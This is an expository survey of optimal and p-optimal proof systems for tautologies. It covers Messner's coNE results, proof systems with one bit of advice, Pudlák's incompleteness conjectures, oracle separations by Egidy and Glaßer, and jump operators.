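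The set of true sentences Con_S(n), with n written in binary, is coNE-hard. A coNE problem reduces to it by adding the axiom "x has no certificate for the answer no" to basic arithmetic. If x has such a certificate, the resulting theory has a contradiction of exponential length, and otherwise it is consistent. So for any proof system for these sentences, another has proofs of some of them that are shorter by more than any polynomial.

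This does not settle the question for TAUT. A rival system for the sentences Con_S(n) may have proofs with only about log n symbols, but a rival system for TAUT has to output the propositional translation τₙ. That translation has more than n symbols, so the system's proofs cannot be that short.

Messner's construction works for any time limit t(n) that grows faster than every polynomial and is easy to compute. To put L in coNP, we would need a polynomial limit such as n^10, but then the argument shows only that the P-proofs are longer by some polynomial, which an optimal system allows. We also cannot always reduce Messner's sets with larger time limits to TAUT. If every problem in the corresponding class reduced to TAUT, the whole class would be in coNP, which the known hierarchy theorems for nondeterministic time rule out.

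### Between NP and coNE

The impossibility results begin just above coNP. L still has no optimal system when the limit is n^(log n), which for n = 1,000 is about 10^30 instead of 2^1000. *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (Egidy and Glaßer, 2024) states this for all sets hard for coNQP, the class of problems whose no-answers have certificates that a program can check in 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c.

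Every nonempty set in NP has an optimal proof system, in which the proofs are the certificates, but no set outside NP is known to have one. Likewise, every nonempty set in P has a p-optimal proof system, but no set outside P is known to have one (Egidy, *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems*, 2026). If P ≠ NP, then SAT is outside P, so whether SAT has a p-optimal system is open.

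Some unproved assumptions imply that optimal systems exist for certain sets outside NP. Messner showed that if NP = coNP, there are arbitrarily complex sets with optimal systems. A proof that no set outside NP has an optimal system would therefore also prove NP ≠ coNP. Yijia Chen, Jörg Flum and Moritz Müller showed that some set in NE but outside NP has an optimal system if the Measure Hypothesis holds, meaning that NP makes up a non-negligible part of E in a precise sense. That set need not be TAUT. Egidy and Glaßer write that no widely believed assumption about complexity classes, including NP ≠ coNP, is known to decide whether optimal systems exist.

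## 2007–2021: Settings where a best proof system exists

If we could list all the sound proof systems, we could combine them into an optimal one, but no program can list exactly the sound ones. For any program H, let Q_H be a proof system that accepts truth tables and also accepts a row of k zeros as a proof of p ∧ ¬p if H halts within k steps. Q_H is sound exactly when H runs forever. A list of all sound systems would therefore let us recognize every program that runs forever and so solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

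A partial list might still be enough. If H runs forever, Q_H is only a truth-table system, and we lose nothing by leaving it out. Beyersdorff and Sadowski worked out what the list has to contain. TAUT has a p-optimal system if and only if some program can list polynomial-time tests R₁, R₂, … such that

- each test accepts only tautologies;
- for every set of tautologies that a program can recognize in polynomial time, some test on the list accepts the whole set.

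Suppose we have such a list. A proof in the new system consists of a system Q, a Q-proof w and a number i. The checker writes down the formula expressing that Q is sound for proofs of the same length as w. If Rᵢ accepts this formula, the checker outputs whatever w proves in Q. A program can easily recognize the soundness formulas of any one system, so if Q is sound, some Rᵢ accepts them all.

Conversely, suppose P is p-optimal, and let t₁, t₂, … be all the polynomial-time functions. Let Rᵢ accept a formula A if tᵢ(A) is a P-proof of A. Since P is sound, Rᵢ accepts only tautologies. Given an easily recognized set X of tautologies, we can extend P by letting each member of X count as a proof of itself. P p-simulates this extended system, so some tᵢ maps each formula in X to a P-proof of it.

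Nobody knows whether such a list exists, so researchers have studied easier versions of the problem, including one with a more lenient way of comparing systems. Toniann Pitassi and Rahul Santhanam showed in 2010 that an optimal system exists for formulas with "for all" and "there exists" if a translated proof may prove a different formula, as long as that formula is true exactly when the original is.

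### One bit of advice

Cook and Krajíček (2007), in *Consequences of the Provability of NP ⊆ P/poly*, let the checker use *advice*, extra bits that depend only on the length of the proof and need not be computable. They showed that some proof system with just one bit of advice for each proof length p-simulates every ordinary proof system.

One bit is enough, even though there are infinitely many programs whose soundness is in doubt, because each pair of a program and an input length can be assigned its own proof length. For example, the rule (a + b)(a + b + 1)/2 + b turns every pair of numbers into a single number from which we can recover both. It turns 7 and 1,000 into 508,528. The advice bit for proofs of length 508,528 can therefore record whether program 7 is sound on inputs of length 1,000, and no other pair uses that bit.

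Cook and Krajíček code four numbers in this way. Given a string w of length m, P does the following:

1. It decodes m into the numbers n, a, i and z. The first n symbols of w are the proof v that P will check, and the rest is padding.
2. It checks that m is at least n^i. The programs are numbered so that program i takes at most n^i steps on n symbols, so P has enough time to run it.
3. It looks up the advice bit for m. This bit is 1 if program i outputs only tautologies on inputs of length n, and 0 otherwise.
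4. If the bit is 1, P runs program i on v and outputs the result. If the bit is 0 or the check in the second step failed, P outputs a fixed tautology.

P is sound because it uses a program only at lengths where the program makes no mistakes. If Q is an ordinary proof system, it is program i for some i, and its advice bits are all 1. To turn a Q-proof into a P-proof, we only have to add padding, choosing z large enough to pass the check in the second step. The padding is polynomial because i is the same for all Q-proofs, but for program 7 and a Q-proof of 1,000 symbols it is at least 10^21 symbols.

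The number a is for systems that use advice themselves. Suppose Q needs 20 bits of advice for proofs of a million symbols. These bits represent a number below 1,048,576, so a P-proof can code them in its length with only a polynomial increase. The person who writes the proof supplies the 20 bits, and P's single bit of advice confirms that Q makes no mistakes with them. P therefore simulates every system that uses at most about log n bits of advice, but this is not a p-simulation, because translating a proof requires knowing Q's advice.

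The construction requires the advice to depend on the length of the proof. If it depended on the length of the formula instead, padding the proof would not give each program its own bit. Beyersdorff, Köbler and Müller (2011), in *Proof Systems that Take Advice*, think current techniques are unlikely to produce an optimal system with advice that depends on formula length.

They also extended the theorem from TAUT to every set of strings, including all recursively enumerable sets, which are the only ones with ordinary proof systems. By Gödel's theorem, no program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic, so these sentences have no ordinary proof system. But they do have one that uses a single bit of advice. If all the sentences are numbered, the proof of sentence x is a row of x ones, and the advice bit for length x is 1 if that sentence is true. The proof contains no argument for the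 sentence, so the checker relies entirely on the bit.

### What the advice bit is worth

Someone designing a checker could not use P without knowing the advice bits. Each bit records whether a program is sound at a certain length, which is what the designer wanted to find out, and a designer who knew the bit could use the program directly. For tautologies, a computer could in principle find the bit by running the program on every input of that length and checking that each output is a tautology, but there are 2^1000 inputs of 1,000 bits. For sets like the true sentences of arithmetic, no program can compute all the bits.

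Beyersdorff and colleagues show that for tautologies the checker can use an oracle instead of advice. The oracle answers questions of the form "does this program ever output a non-tautology on an input of this length?" These questions are in NP because such an input, together with an assignment that makes the output false, certifies a "yes" answer. A designer would need a fast way to confirm a "no" answer, but no short certificate for "no" is known.

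The theorem is also not evidence that TAUT has an ordinary optimal system. Messner proved that coNE-hard sets have no optimal proof system, but Egidy points out that they do have one with a single bit of advice. The two results are compatible because Messner's argument defines a set in terms of all ordinary checkers, which don't include checkers with advice. For these sets, no ordinary system can match the proof lengths of the system with advice.

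For TAUT, nobody knows whether advice shortens proofs. Beyersdorff and colleagues proved that if it never did, even for very simple sets, then an optimal system without advice would exist. Let X be a set in coNP that contains only strings of zeros. With one bit of advice for each length, every member of X can serve as its own proof. If some system without advice simulates this one, the members of X have short certificates, so X is in NP. If every such X is in NP, then NE = coNE, which implies that an optimal system exists.

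An optimal system with advice probably does not have short proofs of all tautologies. If it did, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger complexity classes that starts with P and NP, would collapse to a low level. Most complexity theorists expect it not to collapse at all.

P is useful in proofs even though nobody can run it. In *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property*, Krajíček (2026) uses it to simplify a theorem of Rahul Ilango. Suppose small circuits, one for each n, turn strings of n bits into strings of n + 1 bits. At least half of the longer strings are not outputs of the circuit, and for each such string, a tautology expresses this. Ilango showed that the circuits can be chosen so that, for every ordinary proof system and every polynomial length bound, only finitely many of these tautologies have proofs within the bound. His result assumes Steven Rudich's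 conjecture about pseudorandomness, that some circuits of this kind have outputs that are hard to exclude, even for methods that may use certificates.

Ilango's proof dealt with infinitely many proof systems and then combined the results. Krajíček considers only P, because if some ordinary system had short proofs of these tautologies, P would have them too. The advice causes no difficulty because Rudich's conjecture already allows a different circuit for each length, and the advice bits can be built into the circuit for that length.

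### Allowing some errors

Edward Hirsch and Dmitry Itsykson avoided the listing problem in another way. In *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity*, they study procedures that recognize tautologies but may make some mistakes. They ask only whether a program makes few mistakes on random examples, which a test can estimate, because no test can establish that a program is perfectly sound.

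The procedure receives a formula A and a number d, and it may use random choices. If A is a tautology, the procedure must eventually accept it. Otherwise it should run forever, but a limited rate of wrong acceptances is allowed. This rate is measured under a probability distribution D over the non-tautologies of each length that a program can sample in polynomial time. For example, the program might choose a random assignment and then a random formula that the assignment makes false. A non-tautology is *bad* if the procedure accepts it with probability greater than 1/4, and a sample from D must be bad with probability less than 1/d.

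The exact limit of 1/4 is not important, since repetition reduces the error. We can run 480 copies of the procedure and accept once 180 of them, or three eighths, have accepted. If A is a tautology, about half the copies accept within the procedure's typical running time, so the count usually reaches 180 within that time. If A is a non-tautology that is not bad, at most about a quarter of the copies ever accept, and the probability of reaching 180 is less than 1 in 20,000.

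Hirsch and Itsykson use this to construct an optimal procedure U. Given A, it runs several programs from a list of all programs in parallel, and the number of programs grows slowly with the length of A. When a program accepts A after T steps, U tests it before trusting it:

1. U draws many non-tautologies from D, all of the same length as A.
2. It runs the program many times on each of them, for T steps each time, and marks a sample as a failure if the program accepts it too often.
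3. If there are few failures, U accepts A. Otherwise it ignores this program and waits for the others.

Any correct procedure can be improved by repetition until it almost always passes this test. A program that makes too many mistakes almost always fails it. The improvement matters because sampling cannot reliably distinguish an error rate just below the limit from one just above it. The number of samples and runs is polynomial in d and the length of A, so U is at most polynomially slower than any other correct procedure. But the polynomial is large. For d = 1,000, the test as defined in the proof needs more than 1.8 million samples and more than 12 billion runs on each sample.

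The guarantee also covers only formulas drawn at random from D. If D produces a particular false formula once in a million draws, U may accept that formula every time and still satisfy the definition for d = 1,000. This is a serious weakness if someone wants U to accept a false formula, because they can search for one that U wrongly accepts instead of drawing at random.

U searches for an answer itself instead of checking proofs it is given. A checker that tolerates errors must meet a stronger condition: for most non-tautologies drawn from D, there is no string that it would probably accept as a proof. Sampling formulas is not enough to test this, because the checker might be wrong about just one of exponentially many strings. Hirsch and Itsykson leave open whether an optimal checker of this kind exists, even among those for which a program can efficiently find nearly shortest proofs.

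### Searching within one system

If we fix a sound proof system P, the listing problem disappears, and Levin's universal search (1973) gives a best search program for P. In round r, it runs the first r programs on its list for r steps each and tests their outputs with P's checker, until an output is a proof of the given formula.

Suppose program number 1,000 finds a proof in a million steps. Universal search then succeeds by round 1,000,000. Round r takes about r² steps, not counting the time to check outputs, so the total is about 3 × 10^17 steps. This is slow, but the slowdown is at most polynomial for any fixed program.

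The same method works for any computable function. The survey *On Optimal Inverters* states Levin's theorem that every such function has an optimal algorithm for finding an input that produces a given output. A proof system is a function from proofs to formulas, so finding a proof of a formula means finding an input that produces that formula.

The best search within P may still take much longer than reading the shortest proof. Krajíček gives an example based on a one-way permutation, a function h that rearranges the strings of n bits and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given a string b, consider the formula "if h(x) = b, then a certain bit of x is 0" and the corresponding formula with 1. One of them is a tautology. If P has short proofs that h never maps two strings to the same string, then anyone who knows the string a with h(a) = b can quickly prove the tautology by showing that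 x must equal a. But anyone who finds a proof learns the bit, so if the bit is hard to compute from b, no fast program can find these proofs, even though they are short.

Choosing the proof system along with the search program leads back to the original question, because Krajíček proved that a best combination of the two exists if and only if a p-optimal system exists. One direction uses Levin's universal search. Suppose P is p-optimal and some program finds proofs in another system Q. Running that program and translating its Q-proofs into P-proofs in polynomial time gives a search program for P. Universal search within P is at most polynomially slower than this program.

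For the other direction, suppose universal search within P is at most polynomially slower than every other combination, and let Q be any proof system. Krajíček requires that P include resolution and that substituting truth values not make its proofs much longer.

1. Define a system Q′ that accepts resolution proofs and also accepts a row of n ones as a proof of Q's soundness formula for length n.
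2. A simple program recognizes these soundness formulas and writes down the rows of ones in polynomial time.
3. By assumption, universal search within P must also find P-proofs of the soundness formulas in polynomial time.
4. By Cook's argument, a program that can compute these proofs can translate any Q-proof into a P-proof, so P p-simulates Q.

Since Q could be any proof system, P is p-optimal. Krajíček also derives the equivalence from the 1989 theorem about an optimal algorithm for TAUT.

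At Igor Oliveira's suggestion, Krajíček combined universal search with the system that uses one bit of advice. The resulting algorithm is at least as good as every ordinary search algorithm, up to a polynomial. But it tries proofs of many lengths and needs an advice bit for each length, so it uses polynomially many bits of advice.

### What each setting gives up

A program might recognize many tautologies much faster than any other but also accept one false formula with a million symbols. The system of Cook and Krajíček can use this program at every length where the program makes no mistakes, but finding the advice bits would require finding the mistake. The procedure of Hirsch and Itsykson needs no advice bits, but its random samples would almost never include the false formula, so it might accept that formula too. Universal search within a fixed sound system P can never accept the false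 formula, because that formula has no P-proof. But universal search will be slow on the tautologies that the program recognizes quickly if they have only long proofs in P.

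## 2017–2026: Pudlák's conjectures and what oracles rule out

Pudlák expects that there is no best checker of tautologies among ordinary checkers, which use no advice and tolerate no errors. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* places this conjecture in a family of bounded counterparts to Gödel's theorems. Its logical form is that for every theory T there is a consistent theory S such that T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n).

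### How strong does S have to be?

Gödel's theorem gives a specific sentence that T cannot prove, but the bounded conjecture is only that some suitable S exists. Pudlák proposes that any S that proves T consistent is suitable. An S that is stronger than T but does not prove T consistent may not be enough, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) showed using slow consistency in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*.

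One argument for Pudlák's choice is that short consistency proofs can be chained. If R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n), and S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), then R also has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). To prove this in R, suppose T had a short contradiction. S could verify it, and S also proves that there is none, so S would have a contradiction of polynomial length. But R has a polynomial-length proof that S has no such contradiction.

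Suppose every theory T had such proofs for T plus the axiom that T is consistent. Peano arithmetic would then have them for Peano arithmetic plus its consistency, for that theory plus its own consistency, and so on for any fixed number of steps. Pudlák finds this implausible, but no known result rules it out.

### Search problems that always have a solution

Pudlák's other main conjecture concerns TFNP, the class of search problems in which every input has a solution that a program can check quickly. One example is finding a proper factor of a given number, with any answer allowed if the number is prime. The conjecture is that for every theory T, some problem in TFNP does not reduce to any problem that T proves always has a solution. Equivalently, TFNP has no complete problem.

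Pudlák modeled his TFNP conjecture on a classical theorem. For every theory T, some computable function grows faster than every computable function that T proves to be defined everywhere. Solutions to TFNP problems have polynomial length, so growth cannot separate the problems, and Pudlák instead compares them by how hard it is to find a solution.

Jacques Herbrand proved that a sentence "for all x, φ(x)", where φ has no quantifiers, is consistent exactly when, for every finite list of its instances, some assignment of true and false to the atomic statements makes them all true. For example, the instances of "for all x, R(x) holds exactly when R(s(x)) does not" for x = 0 and x = s(0) are both true if R(0) is true, R(s(0)) is false and R(s(s(0))) is true.

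Every consistent sentence of this form therefore gives a search problem in TFNP, which is to find an assignment for a given list of instances. The search is easy in the example, but Pudlák proved that every problem in TFNP reduces to one of these searches. If the conjecture is true, no theory can account for the difficulty of all these searches.

### Which conjecture implies which

Many of the conjectures are claims that a particular promise class has no complete problem. The disjoint coNP-pairs in the table are pairs of coNP problems with no yes-instance in common.

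| If this is true | then so is this |
|---|---|
| No disjoint NP-pair is complete. | TAUT has no optimal system. |
| TAUT has no optimal system. | TAUT has no p-optimal system, and NP ≠ coNP. |
| UP has no complete problem. | TAUT has no p-optimal system. |
| No disjoint coNP-pair is complete. | TFNP has no complete problem. |
| TFNP has no complete problem. | SAT has no p-optimal system. |
| NP ∩ coNP has no complete problem. | At least one of TAUT and SAT has no p-optimal system. |
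| At least one of TAUT and SAT has no p-optimal system. | P ≠ NP |

The conjectures about TAUT and those about TFNP form two branches. Pudlák could not find a natural conjecture that implies both, but he found a weaker one that follows from either branch. Under this conjecture, for every theory T there is a theory S such that no program can compute, in polynomial time, T-proofs of the sentences "if S proves an NP statement in at most n symbols, that statement is true".

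Khaniki (2019), in *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain*, showed that this weaker conjecture implies the statement in the last row of the table. Together with Pudlák's results, this makes the two equivalent. The main step is to show that if TAUT and SAT both have p-optimal systems, then so do the true formulas "for all x there is a y such that A(x, y)". If TAUT and SAT both have p-optimal systems, some theory T works for both. Let S be any other consistent theory, and suppose we have an S-proof of such a formula.

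1. By substitution, a fast program turns the S-proof into an S-proof of "some y satisfies A(v, y)" for any given value v.
2. The claim that this program works for every v of the right length translates into a tautology. T gives a p-optimal system for TAUT, so we can compute a T-proof of the claim in polynomial time.
3. "Some y satisfies A(v, y)" says that a formula is satisfiable. T gives a p-optimal system for SAT, and T can prove that whatever S proves satisfiable really is satisfiable.
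4. T concludes that for every v there is a suitable y.

Köbler and Messner had shown that a p-optimal system for these "for all, there is" formulas would give BPP a complete problem, so p-optimal systems for TAUT and SAT would be enough.

According to *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* (2019), Pudlák singled out these conjectures because each can be restated as a claim about what theories cannot prove. For instance, TAUT has a p-optimal proof system exactly when a single theory T can prove every proof system sound, given a suitable program for each system. Suppose P is p-optimal and T has the soundness of P as an axiom. T may still be unable to prove that the usual program for a system Q is sound. But some fast function f translates Q-proofs into P-proofs, so we can write another program that runs Q on a proof w, runs P on f(w), and outputs the formula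 only if the two agree. This program computes the same function as Q, and T easily proves that it outputs only tautologies.

### How good are the reasons?

Pudlák's case against an optimal system is that stronger theories and richer classes of formulas both seem to allow shorter proofs, and neither has a natural limit. He is less sure of the related conjectures. He reports little evidence that no disjoint NP-pair is complete, only leans towards the view that no disjoint coNP-pair is complete, and says he has essentially no argument for the conjectures about UP and NP ∩ coNP. The implications in the table add little evidence for these conjectures, because a doubtful conjecture does not support its consequences.

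Egidy and Glaßer regard the expected answer as unclear because no widely believed assumption is known to decide the question. They say this uncertainty sets it apart from other open questions in complexity theory, but add that researchers tend to favour a negative answer. Oracles show that the usual methods cannot derive that answer from a widely believed assumption such as NP ≠ coNP.

### What an oracle shows

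An oracle is a set O of strings. Relative to O, every program, including proof checkers and the programs that define P and NP, can test in a single step whether a given string belongs to O. Formulas may also contain a symbol for membership in O, so TAUT changes too.

Many proofs in complexity theory treat programs as black boxes, and these proofs still work when the programs have an oracle. Such proofs *relativize*. One example is the proof that a polynomially bounded proof system exists exactly when NP = coNP. If a statement is false relative to even one oracle, no relativizing argument can prove it.

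In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found an oracle relative to which P = PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory. One such oracle is the set of true quantified Boolean formulas, because one query to it can replace any polynomial-space computation. Relative to this oracle, NP = coNP and a p-optimal system exists. Relative to the oracle that Krajíček and Pudlák constructed in 1989, no p-optimal system exists. Glaßer and three co-authors later constructed an oracle relative to which there is no complete disjoint NP-pair, and therefore no optimal system. So relativizing arguments cannot settle whether optimal or p-optimal systems exist.

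None of this is evidence about which answer is true, because a theorem can be false relative to an oracle. Lance Fortnow's post *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives a recent example. Every problem that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time has an interactive proof, in which a randomized checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Adam Bouland and colleagues have constructed an oracle relative to which this theorem is false, so its proof does not relativize.

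Pudlák asked for oracles that separate his conjectures, and Khaniki constructed two. Relative to the first, TAUT has a p-optimal system but no disjoint coNP-pair is complete, so TFNP has no complete problem. Relative to the second, every problem in TFNP has a polynomial-time algorithm, but TAUT has no optimal system. Therefore, no relativizing argument can derive either of Pudlák's two main conjectures from the other. Egidy and Glaßer also cite an oracle by Titus Dose relative to which NP ∩ coNP has no complete problem, but some set outside NP has an optimal system. By 2026, Egidy reported that all but one of the possible implications between Pudlák's conjectures had been proved or shown to fail relative to some oracle.

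### An infinite hierarchy without optimal systems

The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how many alternating quantifiers they need. NP problems have the form "there is a certificate y such that...". Problems on the next level have the form "there is a y such that for all z...", and each further level allows one more alternation. All the levels lie inside PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy is infinite, meaning that each level contains problems the level below does not. This is a stronger assumption than NP ≠ coNP, since NP = coNP would collapse every level to NP.

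At the STOC conference in 2025, Egidy and Glaßer presented an oracle relative to which the hierarchy is infinite and no set in PSPACE outside NP has an optimal system. Earlier oracles had only excluded optimal systems for particular sets, such as TAUT, and the sets to which those reduce. The construction considers every polynomial-time function f and every set L in PSPACE:

1. It tries to add strings to the oracle that make f fail as a proof system for L, for example by making f output something outside L. If this works, it is finished with f and L.
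2. Otherwise f will remain a proof system for L whatever strings come later. The construction then looks for members of L with only very long f-proofs, and tries to add short proofs of them to the oracle without f gaining short proofs too. If it can do this infinitely often, f is not optimal.
3. If this also fails, then whenever the oracle gains short proofs, f gains short proofs as well. One can then improve f by guessing such strings and running f as though the oracle contained them. This is safe because f never makes a mistake, whatever the oracle contains. The improved system has polynomial-length proofs of every member of L, so L is in NP.

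The only exceptions are sets in NP, which always have optimal systems. Egidy and Glaßer could start from a known oracle with an infinite polynomial hierarchy because the strings they add form a sparse set, and adding a sparse set to an oracle never changes whether the hierarchy is infinite.

They also built an oracle relative to which NP ≠ coNP and the lack of optimal systems extends far beyond PSPACE. Relative to this oracle, a set whose members a program can list has an optimal system only if its yes-answers have certificates that a program can check in 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. These two oracles were the first evidence that it would be hard to prove that optimal systems exist for sets outside NP.

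### An infinite hierarchy with p-optimal systems

In February 2026, Egidy constructed an oracle relative to which the hierarchy is again infinite, but this time every set in PSPACE has a p-optimal system. The oracle contains the advice bits of Cook and Krajíček's optimal system, so an ordinary checker can look them up.

Storing the advice bits in an oracle is difficult because it creates a circularity. Every program can read the oracle, including the programs whose soundness the bits record and the programs that define the set being proved. Adding a string that records "program k is sound on inputs of length n" could therefore make program k unsound. Real advice avoids this problem because only the checker can read the bits, and they do not affect which statements are true.

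Egidy avoids this by making the string too long for those programs to query. Let K be a PSPACE-complete set, and suppose program k takes a million steps on inputs of length 1,000. It cannot query a string longer than a million symbols, and deciding whether its output belongs to K does not involve such strings. The string for program k and length 1,000 consists of more than a million zeros, and the exact number encodes both k and the length. The construction fills in the oracle in order of string length. When it reaches this string, program k's behaviour on inputs of length 1,000 is already fixed, so the construction can check whether all the program's outputs on those inputs belong to K, and it adds the string exactly when they do.

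The p-optimal system for K then works like Cook and Krajíček's, except that a proof includes k directly and the checker queries the oracle about the corresponding row of zeros instead of reading an advice bit. Since every set in PSPACE reduces to K, they all have p-optimal systems too.

The oracle contains at most one row of zeros of each length, so it is sparse and can be combined with an oracle that makes the hierarchy infinite. Egidy used the same method to combine the 2025 construction with an older oracle relative to which the hierarchy collapses but NP ≠ coNP. This fills the last of four cases:

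| | The hierarchy is infinite | The hierarchy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| TAUT has an optimal system | Egidy, 2026 | Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975 |
| TAUT has no optimal system | Egidy and Glaßer, 2025 | Egidy, 2026 |

A relativizing argument therefore cannot show whether optimal proof systems exist by assuming either that the hierarchy is infinite or that it collapses. Pudlák had been looking for a plausible assumption from which a relativizing argument could prove that no optimal system exists, and the most obvious candidate, an infinite hierarchy, is not strong enough.

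Arguments that do not relativize might still succeed, and complexity theorists have some techniques of this kind. In 2023, Shuichi Hirahara, Zhenjian Lu and Hanlin Ren proposed that current techniques, including these, hold relative to every oracle in PSPACE. If they are right, an oracle of low enough complexity would be a much stronger barrier. Egidy leaves open whether the polynomial hierarchy can even be infinite relative to an oracle in the exponential hierarchy.

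### After the autumn of 2026

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still listed P versus NP as open on 3 December 2026. NP ≠ coNP, NE ≠ coNE and the conjecture that no optimal system exists would each imply P ≠ NP, so nobody has proved any of them. A proof that NP = coNP, or that an optimal system exists, would not settle P versus NP, but no such proof is known either.

There has been progress on nearby problems, though. OpenAI's release in October contained 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, including several in theoretical computer science. Fortnow wrote the next day that none of them brought a solution to P versus NP any closer. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November came nearer to that problem. They concern the permanent of a matrix, which is given by the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026),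 Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c > 0. This bound grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. With c = 1, it is n³ when n = 2^27, and n^10 when n = 2^1000.

Both proofs end with a diagonalization, the method also used to prove Gödel's theorem and to construct Messner's sets without optimal proof systems. Ordinary diagonalization relativizes, so it cannot by itself settle whether TAUT has an optimal proof system. Aaronson suspects that the new proofs avoid an algebraic version of this barrier but does not know how. It is also unknown whether they contain a method that would work for propositional proofs.

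Experts disagree about what to expect next. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the new algorithm for satisfiability, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. He would not guess whether a proof was a day or a year away. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026), and he told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

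A proof of P ≠ NP might not settle much about optimal proof systems. Even NP ≠ coNP would rule out only polynomially bounded systems, and Egidy's oracle shows that no relativizing argument can derive the nonexistence of optimal systems from NP ≠ coNP.

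## 2024–2026: Can a stronger proof system be computed?

If no optimal proof system exists, then for every checker there is another with much shorter proofs of some tautologies. Knowing that a better checker exists does not by itself give a way to find it. One program might be able to read the code of any checker and write the code of a better one, or there might be no single method that works for all checkers.

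Egidy defines a *jump operator* for a set L as a function J on program codes. If a is the code of a proof system for L, J(a) must be the code of a proof system for L that a cannot simulate. If a is not the code of a proof system for L, for example because the program accepts a false formula, J(a) may be anything. J is *recursive* if some program computes it.

A jump operator J for TAUT maps each proof system P to a system J(P) that P cannot simulate. If a recursive jump operator exists, TAUT has no optimal system, because an optimal P would have to simulate J(P). Conversely, if TAUT has no optimal system, we can choose for each P a system that it cannot simulate. These choices form a jump operator, but a program may not be able to compute them. In 2024, Erfan Khaniki asked whether the lack of an optimal system always implies that a recursive jump operator exists.

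### Adding a consistency axiom

Egidy traces the first candidates to Krajíček and Pudlák in 1989 and, implicitly, to Buss in 1985. One of them starts with a proof system P and forms the theory S(P), which has the soundness of P as an axiom. It then adds the axiom that S(P) is consistent and turns the result back into a proof system. A program can do this immediately because it only has to write down two axioms. If P is sound, both axioms are true, so the new system is sound too.

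The construction provably improves on resolution. The basic arithmetic in S(P) can include S¹₂, which proves that extended Frege is sound, so the new system has short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas and resolution does not. Nobody has proved that the construction improves on extended Frege.

The difficulty is easier to see for a theory T and its strong proof system P(T). Adding the axiom Con(T), which states that T is consistent, gives a theory T + Con(T) that proves more than T, since T cannot prove Con(T). If Pudlák's polynomial upper bound applies to T + Con(T), the arguments of 1989 show that P(T) simulates P(T + Con(T)) exactly when T has polynomial-length proofs that T + Con(T) has no contradiction of length n. The only known way for T to prove this in general is to list all the strings of that length.

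However, proving more does not always shorten proofs. Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, refutes a conjecture from an earlier version of the paper. The conjecture was that S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_{S+φ}(n), for a true sentence φ, exactly when elementary arithmetic proves "if S is consistent, so is S + φ". When φ is Con(S), elementary arithmetic cannot prove this implication, because S + Con(S) would then prove its own consistency. So the conjecture would have implied that adding Con(S) always shortens some proofs.

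Hrubeš's self-referential construction gives a counterexample, a true sentence ρ that even S + Con(S) cannot prove, although S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_{S+ρ}(n). If ρ were false, a finite calculation would refute it, so S + ρ would be inconsistent. Elementary arithmetic therefore cannot prove that S + ρ is consistent whenever S is, because S + Con(S) would then prove ρ. It is open whether S also has polynomial-length proofs of Con_{S+Con(S)}(n).

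If adding Con(S) does not help for some sound S, then S has proofs of Con_{S+Con(S)}(n) within some polynomial bound. Monroe shows that even S + Con(S) cannot prove that S has such proofs. If it could, it would also prove, by the reasoning used to chain consistency proofs, that if S is consistent, so is S + Con(S). Since S + Con(S) has the consistency of S as an axiom, it would then prove its own consistency.

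S cannot prove that adding Con(S) helps either, because a proof that S lacks certain short proofs would also prove that S is consistent. Any proof that the operator works on S must therefore use axioms S does not have.

The other candidate from 1989 adds tautologies instead of an axiom. Given P, it adds the formulas τₙ, which express "S(P) has no contradiction of length n", and accepts a row of zeros as a proof of each. These formulas are plausibly hard for P because S(P) already assumes that P is sound. When P is P(T), its soundness is equivalent to the consistency of T, so the formulas state that basic arithmetic plus Con(T) has no short contradiction, which makes the two candidates nearly the same.

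Both cases lack a lower bound. Nobody has shown that any tautologies need proofs of more than polynomial length in ordinary Frege systems or anything stronger. The same gap affects the implicit proofs described earlier, which Krajíček's *Implicit proofs* (2004) uses to turn any system P into a "possibly much stronger" system iP. A proof that any of these operators produces a stronger system from every P would also prove NP ≠ coNP.

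### Gödel's argument and very long formulas

Diagonalization is the obvious method to try, because it gives lower bounds for theories. *Diagonalization in proof complexity* (Krajíček, 2004) starts from a true sentence A(N), much like Friedman's D. A(N) has only about log N symbols, but every T-proof of it has at least N. However, the propositional formula that expresses A(N), like τₙ, is at least as long as this lower bound.

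Krajíček's way around this is to describe the formula with a circuit. The formula is so regular that a small circuit can compute any bit of it from the bit's position. If N is 2^1000, the formula has more than 2^1000 bits, but the size of the circuit is only polynomial in 1,000. This leads to a theorem that at least one of three statements is true:

- Some problem in E needs circuits of exponential size.
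- NP ≠ coNP.
- TAUT has no p-optimal proof system.

To prove it, suppose all three are false. Then some system P is both polynomially bounded and p-optimal.

1. A program can easily recognize the long formulas. Since P is p-optimal, some program computes P-proofs of them in time polynomial in N.
2. Each bit of such a proof is then the answer to a problem in E, with the bit's position as the input. Since the first statement is false, a circuit with about N^δ gates computes all the bits, where δ can be as small as we like.
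3. An ordinary propositional formula, not much larger than that circuit, expresses "the circuit describes a correct P-proof of the long formula". Since P is polynomially bounded, this formula has a P-proof of polynomial length.
4. Let T be S¹₂ with an axiom that formulas proved in this indirect way are tautologies. T can check the short P-proof and conclude A(N). For small enough δ, the whole derivation has fewer than N symbols, which is impossible.

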